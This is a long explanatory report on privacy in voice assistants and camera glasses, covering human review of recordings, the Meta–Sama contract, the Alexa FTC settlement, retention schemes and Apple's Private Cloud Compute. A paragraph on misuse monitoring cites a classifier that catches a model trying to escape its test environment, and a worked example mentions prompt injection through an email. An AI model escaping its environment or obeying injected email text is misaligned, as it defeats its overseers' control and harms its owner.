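Someone who makes ten requests a day produces 3,650 recordings a year. If reviewers hear 0.2% of recordings, which is Google's figure, they would hear about seven of that person's, and the chance that they hear at least one is above 99.9%. If the device records by accident once every two days, the chance that reviewers hear at least one accidental recording in a year is 31% at Google's rate and 84% at 1%, the upper limit of Apple's figure. The real chances may be higher if companies prefer to review difficult clips.

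Removing names gave limited protection. VRT's journalists found people from what they said in the recordings. Google's reviewers sometimes did the same unintentionally, because they had to look up unfamiliar names and addresses to spell them correctly.

### What the companies changed

Apple reacted most strongly. It suspended grading worldwide in early August, and managers in Ireland sent contractors home for the weekend, telling them that the system "was not working". *Apple Opts Out of Saving Siri Recordings by Default* (Reisinger, 2019) reports that at the end of the month Apple apologised for not "fully living up to our high ideals", stopped keeping recordings by default and ended the outside contractors' role. Since then, Apple has asked users to opt in before its own employees may listen. Because it continued to keep computer-generated transcripts from everyone, the change gave less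 protection to what users said than to the audio itself.

Google paused human review across the European Union after the leak. It promised the Hamburg regulator that the pause would last at least three months. Before resuming review, it asked users to confirm that they wanted it to save their audio. Amazon continued its programme and added a setting that let users exclude their recordings.

The default matters a great deal, because most people never change a setting. Someone who has never heard of human review is included under Amazon's opt-out but not under Apple's opt-in. An opt-in should still provide enough recordings to measure quality, despite the usual objection that it leaves a company with too few. If only one user in 100 agreed, a company with a million users would have 10,000 volunteers, enough for the sample of 7,300. However, volunteers may differ from other users, and a company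 that wants to recognise rare accents could end up with hardly any examples.

Neither setting asks the neighbour. An owner who opts in agrees on behalf of everyone in her kitchen.

### The lawsuits over accidental recordings

The disclosures led to lawsuits that were still producing results in 2026. The companies have admitted less than the plaintiffs allege, and neither settlement established who was right.

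| Case | What the company has admitted | What the other side alleges | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siri users v. Apple (US) | False activations happen, and contractors heard some recordings | Apple disclosed private conversations to third parties, including advertisers | Apple agreed to pay $95 million and denied wrongdoing |
| Google Assistant users v. Google (US) | False activations happen, and contractors heard some recordings | Google used accidental recordings to target advertising | Google agreed to pay $68 million and denied wrongdoing |
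| Alexa users v. Amazon (US) | People review a small sample | Amazon recorded private conversations and kept them for its own use | A judge let the case proceed as a nationwide class action in July 2025 |
| French inquiry into Siri | Apple reviewed recordings in 2019 | Apple collected and analysed recordings without valid consent | Paris prosecutors opened an investigation in 2025 |

The Apple settlement does not prove that phones listen to conversations in order to sell advertising, though people often cite it as proof. Two plaintiffs said they had seen advertisements for Air Jordan shoes and Olive Garden restaurants after talking about them, but no court tested their claim, and Apple says it has never sold Siri data or used it for marketing profiles. The claim that people reviewed recordings has much better support, because Apple confirmed it.

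American owners could claim at most $20 per device, for up to five devices. At that rate, $95 million would cover 4.75 million devices, before lawyers' fees. Apple made about $95 million in profit every nine hours in its 2024 financial year, so a company deciding whether to risk the same again would probably care more about the publicity than the money.

The Amazon class action could have a larger effect, because the users also want an injunction, a court order that would change what Amazon does. The class includes only people who registered an Alexa device, so it excludes guests and children whose voices Alexa captured.

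The French case depends largely on Thomas Le Bonniec, who reviewed Siri recordings for a subcontractor in Cork in 2019 and went public the following year because he thought regulators had done too little. The Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights group, used his testimony in a complaint it filed in February 2025. The case is still at the investigation stage, and his direct knowledge is of a programme that Apple has since changed. But prosecutors can demand internal documents, so they may establish how many recordings Apple kept and for how long, which the American settlement did not.

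### What workers in Nairobi saw

On 27 February 2026, the Swedish newspapers *Svenska Dagbladet* and *Göteborgs-Posten* reported that contractors in Kenya were viewing footage from Meta's glasses, according to TechCabal's *Kenyan workers training Meta's AI glasses*. The Kenyan freelance journalist Naipanoi Lepapa worked with the newspapers on the investigation. The contractors worked for Sama, an outsourcing company that labelled video, images and speech for Meta, according to Ars Technica's *Meta cuts contractors who reported seeing Ray-Ban Meta users have sex* (2026). They marked and described objects so that Meta's models could learn to recognise them.

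The workers described clips of people undressing, using the toilet and having sex, as well as bank cards and financial documents. "I don't think they know, because if they knew they wouldn't be recording," one of them said of the wearers. In one case, glasses lying on a bedside table recorded the wearer's partner, who had never agreed to it, according to *Meta promised it wouldn't spy on you with its AI smart glasses* (Gioino, 2026).

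Unlike VRT's evidence, the public evidence about Sama rests mainly on what workers said. They could not bring recording devices into the building, and outsiders have no set of leaked clips to count, so nobody outside Meta and Sama knows whether intimate footage made up one clip in 100 or one in 100,000. The workers' accounts are still credible, because several people gave similar ones and Meta confirmed that contractors review such data. The rule against recording devices also helped protect the people in the footage from a leak like the one VRT relied on, in which a contractor gave journalists more than 1,000 private recordings.

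### Which footage people could see

Ordinary photos and videos taken with the glasses go to the wearer's phone, and UploadVR reports that neither Meta nor its contractors look at them. Reviewers receive material from Meta AI, including some of the pictures taken and answers given when wearers ask about their surroundings. They can also receive video clips from Live AI, which Meta offers in the United States and Canada for continuous conversation with the assistant.

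A change in late 2024 made unintended pictures more likely. Previously, the wearer had to say "Hey Meta, look and tell me" before the assistant would use the camera. After the change, the assistant could infer from a question such as "what kind of plant is this?" that it needed a picture. If the glasses mishear a remark as "Hey Meta", the words that follow may now be enough to trigger the camera. Hamburg's investigators found that the first-generation glasses rarely made this mistake, so it may account for only a small part of what the workers saw. Live AI sessions that wearers forgot to end could also account for some of it.

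Reports disagree about whether wearers chose to share this material. Gioino writes that they had opted into sharing data for AI training. UploadVR says that there was no way to opt out, and The Decoder reports that users can't turn the processing off. Meta's own statement fits the second account better. A spokesperson quoted in Hong's *'Feeding the beast'* (2026) said, "If you use Meta AI, we may review that data," without mentioning any choice beyond using the assistant. Europeans can object to Meta training on their conversations, but that is a way to opt out, not to opt in.

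Meta says it filters the data first, including by blurring faces and number plates. The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract with the people who saw* says that nobody anonymised the footage. That is probably too strong, since the workers quoted elsewhere complained that the filter sometimes failed, which implies it sometimes worked.

Even a good filter will fail often with video. Suppose it misses 1% of the images in which a face appears, and a 30-second clip contains 300 images. If the misses were independent, the chance that at least one image shows the face would be

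1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

In practice, misses cluster, for instance when someone turns her head in poor light, so the true figure would be lower. But a reviewer needs only one clear image to recognise somebody. Blurring faces also leaves naked bodies and bank card numbers visible, and a woman filmed on the toilet would be unlikely to feel that Meta had protected her privacy just because a stranger could not see her face.

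### The end of Sama's contract

Meta ended its contract with Sama less than two months after the report. On 16 April 2026, Sama gave 1,108 employees six days' notice of redundancy, according to The Next Web. TechCabal's *Sama to lay off over 1,100 Kenyan workers after Meta contract ends* reports that the contract had supported a large share of Sama's staff in Nairobi.

Meta said that Sama didn't meet its standards, but didn't say which ones. Sama replied that Meta had never notified it of any failure. Naftali Wambalo, a co-founder of the Africa Tech Workers Movement, accused Meta of retaliating against workers who had spoken out and of enforcing "standards of secrecy". The timing supports his accusation but doesn't prove Meta's motive. Meta may have wanted to distance itself from a scandal, or it may have considered the interviews a breach of confidentiality, which would be close to what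 Wambalo alleges. Whatever Meta intended, reviewers at other contractors can see that more than 1,000 people lost their jobs after a few of them talked to journalists.

Meta told Fortune in September that it may still review what people share with its assistant, so other workers presumably do the job now that the contract has ended.

Sama's history with Meta shows how this kind of work can harm people. Until 2023 its staff in Nairobi also moderated Facebook posts, looking at graphic violence and sexual abuse for as little as $1.50 an hour. Of 144 former moderators whom doctors assessed, 81% had severe or extremely severe symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder. They were taking part in a lawsuit, so they are not a random sample, but the rate is still alarming. Former moderators have been fighting Meta and Sama in court since 2022 over low pay and poor mental health support, according to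 WHIO.

Footage from camera glasses worn all day is harder to label than pictures of kitchens, because neither the company nor the worker knows what the next clip will contain. The Next Web reports that the workers couldn't flag footage they thought the glasses had captured without consent, and that they could lose their jobs for refusing a task.

At least 300 contractors in Cork lost their jobs in 2019 after Apple suspended grading. Google investigated the reviewer who leaked the clips, according to Netimperative's *'Blazing rows and bedroom chatter'* (2019). Google had a legitimate reason to investigate, since the leak was itself a privacy breach, but neither company offered reviewers a safer way to raise the problem outside the company.

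### The American lawsuits and the senators' letter

Gina Bartone and Mateo Canu sued Meta and the glasses' manufacturer, Luxottica of America, on 4 March 2026, five days after the Swedish report. They accuse the companies of advertising the glasses as "designed for privacy, controlled by you" while concealing that people abroad would view the footage. Meta denies the allegations, and no court has ruled on them.

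Meta's best defence is probably its terms, under which review of users' conversations with the assistant "can be automated or manual". Brian Hall, a privacy lawyer whom Gioino interviewed, thought this left Meta's liability unclear. The plaintiffs can answer that a buyer who reads "controlled by you" on an advertisement shouldn't have to look for an exception in the terms. A judge may well leave that question to a jury.

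An amended complaint of 31 August added plaintiffs who never bought the glasses but appeared in the footage. The plaintiffs argue that even a bystander who notices the glasses and agrees to be recorded hasn't agreed to let strangers overseas inspect the recording. Their consent argument is strong, but bystanders have a harder legal case to make than buyers. Buyers can say that Meta's advertising misled them, but bystanders bought nothing and never accepted any terms, so they need a law that protects them directly. Hall doubts that American privacy law does this well. The court has since combined several cases, and the proposed bystander class will test how well the law protects bystanders, according to Law360's *Meta Smart Glasses Suit Will Test Privacy Law For Bystanders*.

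More suits followed in the autumn. In September more than 70 people sued Meta, claiming that it had exposed intimate images of them to workers who labelled data. Law360's *Meta Glasses Record Convos Without Being Asked, Suit Says* describes another case, in which a user alleges that his glasses recorded several conversations although he hadn't said the wake word. Other owners had made similar complaints online in October. Meta said it had fixed the problem but didn't explain the cause, according to Yildirim's *Senators Launch Inquiry Into Meta's 'Pervert Glasses'* (2026).

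Senators Ron Wyden and Edward Markey wrote to Meta in late October, distinguishing review for a service that the person in the picture knowingly requested from "exposing unsuspecting individuals' intimate moments to strangers for AI training" (quoted in Cole, 2026, *Senators Demand Meta Answer for 'Pervert Glasses' Following 404 Media Investigation*). The distinction is useful because it depends on the permission of the person in the picture, whereas a setting in the app records only the wearer's permission.

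Two senators sent Meta a letter asking which images it uses for training, whether it assessed the risk of voyeurism, and whether people can have their data deleted. They gave Meta until 25 November to answer, according to *Senators send stern letter to Meta over privacy risks* (Mangalam, 2026). The letter has no legal force, so Meta could answer selectively. Britain's Information Commissioner has also asked Meta for information, and Kenya's data protection authority has opened an investigation. These inquiries may matter more because both regulators can enforce the law.

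### Seven years apart

| | Voice assistants, 2019 | Meta's glasses, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Notice to users | Google's terms mentioned recording but not human listeners | Meta's terms mentioned manual review, while its advertising promised control |
| Notice to bystanders | None about reviewers | A recording light at most, and nothing about reviewers |
| Filtering before review | Google replaced user names, but voices stayed recognisable | Meta blurred faces and number plates, with failures |
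| Help for reviewers | Google gave clear instructions only for passwords and account numbers | Workers had no way to flag footage captured without consent |
| Who revealed the practice | Reviewers, in Google's case with recordings | Reviewers, in interviews |
| Main response | Pauses, new settings and, at Apple, an apology | The end of the contractor's contract |

Notice and filtering had improved somewhat by 2026, but the companies' responses had not. Within months of the 2019 scandal, all three companies gave users new choices over human review, whereas Meta's most visible response was to change who did the reviewing. Meta had also had seven years to learn from that scandal, and pictures from a bedroom are more revealing than most sound clips.

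In both years the public learned about the practice from the reviewers. No regulator, customer or outside researcher had found it, because nobody else could see that part of the system.

### Whether software could replace the reviewers

Some people therefore defend human review as a form of oversight. Reviewers notice things that the company's measurements don't capture, such as a speaker that wakes during arguments, and they can recognise that a recording is wrong even when the software handled it as designed. Reviewers who labelled footage from bathrooms told a newspaper about it, whereas a program would have kept labelling the footage.

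Reviewers who heard an apparent assault had very little power to protect anyone. One of VRT's sources had to transcribe a recording of a woman in obvious distress, and there were no clear guidelines on what to do. Rules for such cases are hard to write, because the clip may be days old or come from a television drama, and few people want recordings from their own speaker reported to the police. Still, a company that has people review recordings should at least tell them whom to call when they hear a possible assault.

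Software can now do much of the routine work. A larger model can transcribe a clip again and flag any differences from the first transcript. It can also rate answers and produce artificial speech for training, for which the correct text is already known. When software does this work, workers don't have to watch someone undress or listen to a conversation about a divorce, and the people recorded aren't exposed to strangers.

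A second model used to check an assistant may make the same mistakes as the assistant. Suppose an assistant gets 50,000 requests wrong, 40,000 of them from people with accents common in its training data and 10,000 from people with rarer accents. If the second model catches 95% of the mistakes in the larger group and 30% in the smaller one, it catches 82% overall, but 7,000 of the 9,000 mistakes it misses affect people with rarer accents. The company wouldn't find this out unless someone who understands those accents listened to a sample of the recordings.

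People are good at checking whether the software's judgement is sound, but they can't find every rare failure without looking at an enormous amount of private material. A reviewer who examines 1,000 randomly chosen clips and finds nothing wrong can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of all clips are faulty, which could still mean up to about 3,000 faulty clips in a million.

Software should probably do most of the reviewing, while people check a small sample from users who have opted in. Reviewers should also be able to report problems to a regulator without losing their jobs. This would keep most of what human review contributes to oversight and expose far fewer users to it.

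Asking owners to opt in wouldn't protect a neighbour whose voice is recorded, because the neighbour can't opt in. A company could have software remove every clip that contains a voice other than the owner's before a person hears it. But those clips are the most likely to be false activations, so reviewers would underestimate how often the device activates by mistake in a busy kitchen. The company would have to count the clips it removed and publish the number.

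## The US government's case against Amazon over Alexa recordings

Human reviewers heard only a small sample of what people said to Alexa, but by default Amazon kept everyone's recordings indefinitely. In May 2023 the US government sued the company over what it had kept and failed to delete. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, had investigated, and the Department of Justice filed the case on its behalf. Amazon had already agreed to settle, so the allegations never went to trial.

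The case followed a 2019 complaint by advocacy groups including Fairplay and the Center for Digital Democracy, according to EPIC's *FTC Announces $25 Million Fine Against Amazon for Kids Privacy Violations* (2023). Chapelboro's *FTC Urged by Child Advocates to Investigate Amazon's Alexa* describes a test the groups had filmed. A child asked an Echo Dot Kids Edition to remember facts about her, including her walnut allergy. An adult then tried to delete everything, including the recordings and transcripts. When the child asked Alexa what it remembered, it still mentioned the walnuts.

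### What Amazon kept

Amazon began selling the Echo Dot Kids Edition in May 2018 for about $70. To set it up, a parent created a profile with the child's name, birth date and gender. More than 800,000 children under 13 had a profile, according to the Department of Justice's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Relief* (2023). Whenever a child asked for a joke or a story, Amazon saved the audio and a transcript and tied both to the profile. It kept them indefinitely unless a parent intervened, even if the child had stopped using Alexa years earlier.

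Amazon said it needed to keep the recordings to answer children's requests, to let parents review them, and to improve Alexa's speech recognition. The government replied that answering a request takes a few seconds, and that neither of the other purposes requires keeping a recording forever.

The first reason is very weak, but the other two have some merit. Parents can oversee a six-year-old's use of the product by reading what the child asked, though they hardly need those early questions when the child is sixteen. Children also speak differently from adults, so a speech recogniser trained only on adults would serve them badly. But a company can train on recent recordings and replace them as new children start using the product, so it doesn't need to keep any one child's recordings permanently.

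Amazon's handling of deletion was the more serious failure, because parents and other users believed their data had been deleted. Until mid-2019, when a user deleted a recording, both the "play" button and the text disappeared from the app. Amazon had deleted the audio but kept a transcript in another data store, where it could still use the words to improve its products. Nobody outside the company could have discovered this by checking the app.

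Amazon kept location data from the Alexa phone app for even longer after users asked for its deletion. It discovered the problem in February 2018 and treated it as fixed that October, but learned in April 2019 that the fix hadn't worked. It took corrective action in September 2019, then found further deletion errors on five occasions, the last in early 2022. The remaining copies were in secondary storage that deletion requests didn't reach, and employees regularly used data from that storage to improve Alexa.

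From this record, Amazon seems more likely to have lost track of its own copies than to have decided to defy its users, though the result for users was the same. If so, a well-meaning company could easily make the same mistake.

The government also alleged that 30,000 Amazon employees could access Alexa users' voice recordings between August 2018 and September 2019. It said about half of them had no business need to, and many didn't work on Alexa devices. The figure counts everyone who could open the recordings, whether or not they did. But every account with unnecessary access is another one that a curious employee or a hacker could misuse.

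### What the settlement changed

The Department of Justice's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2023), which a federal judge approved that July, imposed a $25 million penalty on Amazon, or at most about $31 for each child's profile. Amazon also had to post notices about the case for six months and explain publicly how it keeps and deletes voice recordings.

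The order applies to Alexa and any "comparable successor", so it should also cover Alexa+. The table compares the main allegations with the terms.

| Allegation | What Amazon must now do | What the order still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon kept children's recordings indefinitely | Delete the data in child profiles unused for 18 months, unless a parent objects | Profiles in regular use have no time limit |
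| Transcripts survived deletion | Delete audio and full transcripts on request | Amazon may keep records it can't reasonably link to a person, and messages sent to someone else |
| Location data survived deletion | Delete it on request and run a privacy programme for 20 years | Amazon may keep imprecise coordinates it can't link to a person |
| Amazon used data it should have deleted to improve Alexa | Stop using deleted data to build or improve products | Amazon may go on using products it built before the deletion |
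| Too many employees had access to recordings | Not mislead users about who has access | The required access controls cover location data, not voice |

The 18-month rule is weaker than it sounds. Amazon has 90 days to delete the data after it identifies an unused profile, so a child's recordings can remain for about 21 months after her last request. If she asks her grandparents' Echo for one song under her profile each Christmas, the profile never becomes inactive. The rule doesn't cover children without a profile.

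Deleting recordings also doesn't undo the training Amazon has already done with them. If a parent deletes her son's recordings in June, Amazon can't use them to train a new model in July, but it can keep using a speech model it trained on them in May. The FTC commissioner Alvaro Bedoya wrote that "machine learning is no excuse to break the law", but the order applies that principle only to later training.

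Amazon denied breaking the law. It said that it had discussed its approach with the FTC before launching the children's service, that it required a parent's consent, and that it kept recordings so parents could see how their children used Alexa. By 2023, customers could also choose to save no recordings or have Amazon delete them automatically after three or 18 months. These controls are useful, but Amazon introduced automatic deletion only in September 2019, two months after the FTC's first formal demand for information. In its reply, Amazon also did not explain why the transcripts and locations survived deletion, beyond saying generally that it audits and improves its controls.

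Tessa Gorman, then the acting US attorney in Seattle, said that some parents might be "delighted" to have the recordings for sentimental reasons, but that this should be the parent's decision, according to the Department of Justice's *Amazon Agrees to Injunctive Relief and $25 Million Civil Penalty*. Deleting recordings by default after a few months, with a button to save a favourite clip, would suit these parents without keeping everyone else's recordings.

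### Ring, the new children's rule and a fake listening service

On the same day, the FTC announced a $5.8 million settlement with Ring, Amazon's home security camera company. The FTC alleged that Ring had let any employee or contractor view customers' private videos, and that weak security had let hackers take over accounts and cameras. The two settlements totaled more than $30 million, according to Law360's *United States v. Amazon.com, Inc. et al* (2023). Ring also had to delete models and algorithms derived from videos it had reviewed unlawfully, a stronger remedy than the one in the Alexa case.

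The Alexa case relied partly on the rule that implements the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), a 1998 law protecting children under 13. In 2023 the rule let a company keep a child's data only as long as was "reasonably necessary", and Amazon and the government disagreed about what that meant for a voice recording. The FTC amended the rule in January 2025 and gave companies until April 2026 to comply with most of the changes. Four of them matter for voice assistants:

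- Companies may not keep children's data indefinitely. They must publish a retention policy that gives the purpose, the business need and a timeframe for deletion.
- Personal information now includes voiceprints, the measurements that software uses to recognise a speaker.
- Companies need separate parental consent before disclosing a child's data to others, unless the service depends on the disclosure. The FTC doesn't consider training AI to be such a case.
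- A company may answer a child's spoken request without parental consent if it collects no other personal information, uses the audio only to respond, and deletes it immediately afterwards.

Under the amended rule, Amazon would find it very hard to defend keeping a child's recordings until a parent deletes them. The last change is also practical, because a speaker can answer a visiting six-year-old without first getting her parents' consent. COPPA does not cover teenagers, so for them, as for adults, the FTC relied on its general power to act against unfair or deceptive practices.

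Amazon had promised users that they could "view, hear, and delete" their recordings, and deception is easiest to establish when a company has made a specific promise. A company that promised less would be harder to charge with deception, although the FTC could still argue that its practices were unfair.

The FTC's latest case about listening devices also concerned a false promise. Cox Media Group and two partner firms sold small businesses a service called Active Listening, which they claimed could detect what people wanted to buy from conversations near their phones, televisions and smart speakers. The service could not do this, according to PPC Land's *Cox Media Group faces 20 years of FTC oversight*. The firms instead bought email lists from data brokers and resold them at a markup. In August 2026 the FTC (2026) finalised orders requiring the three firms to pay $930,000 in total.

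People who suspect that advertisers listen through their phones often pointed to Cox's marketing as evidence. The case removes that evidence, though it doesn't establish what other companies do. It also means regulators have to check claims of surveillance as carefully as claims of privacy.

### What one request leaves behind

The Alexa complaint mainly concerned audio, transcripts and locations. A current assistant can create more kinds of data. If the owner of a speaker says "tell the plumber Thursday works" while her neighbour is talking about a divorce, the request could leave seven records.

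| Record | What it might contain | Does deleting the voice recording reach it? |
|---|---|---|
| Audio | The owner's words and part of the neighbour's remark | Yes |
| Transcript | "Tell the plumber Thursday works" | It should, but at Amazon it often didn't until mid-2019 |
| Model input | The transcript, plus contacts, calendar entries and earlier messages that the software added | Possibly, but owners can rarely check |
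| Memory entry | "The plumber is coming on Thursday" | Often not, if the assistant keeps memories in a separate list |
| Action record | The message, the recipient and the time | Often not, and the plumber keeps his copy |
| Derived profile | "Probably renovating a house" | Often not |
| Training copy | The clip with a corrected transcript, or a model trained on it | Perhaps the clip, but not a model already trained on it |

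Not every assistant creates all seven, and makers can design their delete buttons differently, so the last column gives likely answers rather than the behaviour of a particular product.

Model input deserves more attention than it gets. When the owner mentions the plumber, the software may search her messages for his name and add the results to her request before sending it to the language model. A five-word request could then become several pages of text, including a message from her doctor that happened to mention plumbing. If a company logs that text to find bugs, the log reveals far more about her than the recording does.

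The order against Amazon doesn't fit memory entries well. For adults, Amazon must delete audio and "full-text transcripts", but a memory entry such as "The plumber is coming on Thursday" is neither. Children have broader protection because Amazon must delete all personal information Alexa collected from a child if a parent asks. An adult who clears her recordings might reasonably expect the assistant to forget what it learned from them, but the order doesn't clearly guarantee that.

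Meta also splits the history from its glasses in a way that users could easily miss. The second log of voice requests that Hamburg's investigators found in the Meta AI app is under a different menu from the chats, so users have to clear each separately. In autumn 2025 they couldn't delete all their chats at once, and Meta added a button for this only in spring 2026, PPC Land reports. When users withdrew consent to storing voice recordings, Meta stopped saving new ones but didn't delete the old ones. The setting for withdrawing consent was several menus deep, while the "Data & Privacy" section offered only a data export.

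American owners of Meta's Ray-Ban glasses have less choice. Meta saves their voice recordings by default, may use them to train its AI, and doesn't let them turn this storage off, according to The Decoder's *Meta Ray-Ban smart glasses now record your voice by default*. They can delete interactions in the app, but only one at a time.

A better delete button would list the seven kinds of record before deleting anything, let the owner choose among them, and show which copies it couldn't delete. The FTC advises companies to delete files in backups and separate databases too. That is the right standard, but a company can meet it only if it knows where those files are.

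### Why deleting everything isn't the answer

Keeping no logs is the simplest way to prevent these problems, but somebody will need logs to investigate if an agent spends money or unlocks a door by mistake. Without them, the owner has only her memory and the company's account of what happened.

A log kept for investigations can also harm the person it was meant to protect. The German magazine *c't* reported that in 2018 a man in Germany asked Amazon for his own data and received about 1,700 voice recordings of a stranger. Its journalists identified the stranger from the recordings. Amazon blamed human error. The law that let the man request his data is a good one, but any way of giving people access to a log can also expose it to the wrong person.

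Courts can also demand logs. Prosecutors in Arkansas sought recordings from an Echo while investigating a 2015 death. Amazon resisted until the suspect agreed to release them, and prosecutors later dropped the murder charge. Recordings can help an innocent person, but people who ask a speaker about a medical symptom or a divorce lawyer probably don't consider that someone could subpoena the recording.

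The government's complaint about Alexa concerned the reuse of recordings. A company that keeps a transcript to fix mistakes can later use it to train a model or sell something. A policy that limits how the transcript may be used helps, but deleting the transcript is more reliable because anyone with access to it can ignore the policy.

A useful log should therefore hold enough to explain what the assistant *did*, and as little as possible of what people around it said.

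### Testing one retention scheme

Suppose a maker adopts the following rules:

1. It deletes ordinary audio, transcripts and model inputs after seven days.
2. It keeps the audio of a purchase or an unlocked door for 100 days, cut down to the request and any spoken confirmation.
3. It keeps an action record for a year. This contains the time, the device, the request as the software understood it, the action taken, any confirmation, the software version and a list of the messages or files the model consulted.
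4. The owner can read all of these in one place. Employees can open them only when she reports a problem, and she can see who did.
5. The maker trains on none of it unless she opts in.

The 100 days are based on American credit card law, which generally gives a customer 60 days to dispute a wrong charge in writing after the card company sends the first statement that includes it. With monthly statements, the purchase could already be about 31 days old by then. That makes 91 days, and the other nine are a margin.

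To see what the scheme does to the amount of stored speech, multiply the number of recordings a day by the number of days the maker keeps them. With ten requests a day and one false activation every two days, the maker holds

10.5 × 7 ≈ 74 recordings.

Two purchases a month add about seven more. A company that kept everything would have around 19,000 recordings after five years. A hacker who broke in on a given day would instead get about 80 clips and a year of action records. The action records could still be harmful, since a list of times when the front door was unlocked can suggest when the house is empty, but they don't include the sound of a child crying, an argument or a conversation about divorce.

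On 3 March the assistant orders ten water filters for $240. The owner sees the charge 34 days later, on 6 April, and says she wanted only two. The ordinary audio is gone, but the purchase clip and the action record remain.

If the action record contains "order ten filters" but she says "two" in the clip, the speech recogniser misheard her. If both contain "order more filters", the language model chose the quantity. If a television character answers "yes" to the confirmation in the clip, nobody in the house agreed to the purchase. The remaining possibility is prompt injection through an email. The model input would have shown this directly, but the maker deleted it after a week. The list of consulted messages still includes the email, so she can open it unless she has deleted it.

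The scheme works well here only because of its exception for purchases. If the maker deleted all audio after seven days, nobody could tell whether the voice was hers, her son's or the television's. Audio alone wouldn't show whether the model had read a malicious email.

If the company that keeps the record also sold the filters, it would be judging a complaint against itself with evidence that only it controls. The assistant could send the owner a copy of the action record when it places the order, with a digital signature that would expose later changes. She would then have her own evidence before any dispute arose.

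If the owner asks the maker on 10 March to delete everything, the maker should erase the audio, transcripts, model inputs and memory entries at once. Before erasing the purchase clip, it should warn her that she may need it to dispute a charge, then let her decide.

Deletion is harder to handle for the action record, because the person deleting it may not be the owner. Amazon lets people say "Alexa, delete what I just said", so her son could order a video game and then use the command to remove the evidence. The maker could delete the words and leave a single line, such as "$70 purchase, kitchen speaker, 19:42; request deleted at 19:44", which would expire after a year like any other action record. The owner could then see that something happened, but what anyone said would not be preserved.

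Amazon already has to do something similar. Under the settlement, it must create records of deletion requests and its responses for ten years, and keep each record for five years. Each deletion request therefore creates a new record, because investigators couldn't otherwise check whether Amazon complied.

Erasing every copy is mainly an engineering problem. One common method is to encrypt each recording with its own key and destroy the key when the owner asks for deletion, which makes every encrypted copy unreadable, including those in backups. The method fails if an employee has already decrypted the transcript and pasted it into a separate table for a research project. For years, deletion requests to Amazon failed to remove secondary copies like this, so the maker would also need to stop employees from creating them or track each one.

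An auditor could test whether deletion works by saying a phrase to the device that nobody would say by accident, such as "purple walnut forty-one", deleting it, and then searching the maker's storage for it. The advocates' walnut test in 2019 was similar, but they could check only what Alexa repeated back. The Department of Justice and the FTC may pose as consumers to monitor Amazon's compliance and can demand documents from the company, so they could investigate both what Alexa repeats and what Amazon stores.

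The scheme can't undo training that has already happened. A maker could reduce the problem by waiting 30 days before using any recording for training, so that an owner who opted in would have time to change her mind.

The neighbour has no account, so she can't ask for deletion in the app, but the seven-day limit still protects her. If an ordinary recording captures her remark about the divorce, the maker deletes the recording within a week, even if the owner never opens the settings.

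## Private cloud processing and what the provider can no longer see

A device maker that deletes ordinary recordings after seven days can still read them until then. Private cloud processing is meant to remove that access too, by using servers that even their operator can't see into. Apple introduced such a system in 2024, and Google followed in November 2025.

On either system, a neighbour's remark about her divorce could pass through a data centre without leaving a copy an employee can open. But the maker loses its usual way of noticing that an owner is using the assistant to keep track of the neighbour, or that the assistant has started sending messages nobody asked for.

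### How companies normally watch for misuse

On an ordinary AI service, the company's servers can read every request. A classifier, usually a smaller model, scores the request and the answer for signs of misuse such as fraud or threats, and the service blocks or flags anything above a threshold. The company often also stores the conversation under the user's account. Staff can then ban someone who breaks the rules or, after something has gone wrong, reconstruct what the assistant did.

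Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that the company, which develops the Claude models, uses in its own tests. The classifier detects when a model aggressively tries to escape its test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access. It then blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

A classifier can check a request in an instant without storing it, but an investigation requires a stored copy and a ban requires an account. Suppose a man asks his speaker, over several weeks, when his neighbour's car usually leaves, which evenings her lights are off and what the courier left at her door. A classifier would probably allow each question, and only someone who could link all three to one account would see that he was monitoring her.

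### What happens to a request on Apple's servers

Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes a server that can read a request to answer it but is supposed to be unable to do anything else with it. Apple couldn't use end-to-end encryption, as it does for iMessage, because a model has to read the request. For example, the owner of a HomeView might ask it to move the plumber's visit because of a hospital appointment, a task too hard for the display's own model.

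1. The display asks for available servers. Apple's load balancer, which distributes the work, offers a small group of them without knowing who is asking.
2. Each server sends a signed fingerprint of the software it is running. The display looks for that fingerprint in a public log and sends nothing if it isn't there.
3. The display encrypts the request so that only the servers it has checked can decrypt it. The load balancer can't.
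4. A relay that another company operates passes the request on, which hides the household's internet address from Apple.
5. One server decrypts the request, runs the model, returns the answer and deletes the data.

In addition to the deletion command, Apple uses a security chip that creates a new encryption key for the server's storage at every restart. The chip never saves the old key, so anything left on the disk becomes unreadable.

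Apple also left out general-purpose logging and the remote shell, which engineers normally use to log into a server and inspect it. The only logs and metrics that can leave the machine are those Apple has specified in advance and audited. An Apple engineer dealing with an outage therefore shouldn't be able to copy a request, even by accident.

The server still has to know that a request comes from a genuine customer, without learning which one. Apple uses a single-use token based on what cryptographers call a blind signature. In its simplest form, the display picks a token *m* and a random number *r* and sends Apple

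*m* × *rᵉ* mod *N*,

where *e* and *N* are public. Apple signs this by raising it to its secret exponent *d*, which gives *mᵈ* × *r* mod *N*. The display divides by *r* and has *mᵈ*, a valid signature on a token that Apple has never seen. When the token arrives with a request, Apple can check the signature but can't tell which device it signed it for.

The load balancer doesn't receive users' identities, so a hacker who controls one server can't steer a particular user's requests to it. But if he could read one request in every 1,000, he would still read about four a year from a user who made 3,650. He wouldn't know whose they were unless they included a name or an address, which people often give when they ask an assistant to arrange something.

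The public log lets outsiders check Apple's promises. Apple can't remove a release from the log without detection, and it publishes each release's software within 90 days. A flawed release could therefore handle requests for up to three months before outsiders could examine it, though Apple couldn't hide afterwards that it had used that release. Researchers can also run a simulated server on a Mac, and Apple pays for important findings.

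In *PCC* (2024), the security firm Trail of Bits called the protection against steering a "really interesting design idea" that nobody had applied to machine learning before. Its main question was whether Apple would one day train models on the requests, since deleting a request doesn't undo training on it. Apple says it uses the data only to fulfil the request, which would rule out training, so owners would have reason to worry if that wording changed.

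In 2026 Apple began running some of the most demanding requests, including those in which the model uses tools, in Google's data centres. *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* states that Apple's devices will still trust only software that Apple has approved. The software check relies on security hardware from at least two independent vendors wherever a compromised component could leak data. Apple phased in the full protections during a preview that summer, so the first users had less protection than the design specifies.

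### Google's servers, and no server at all
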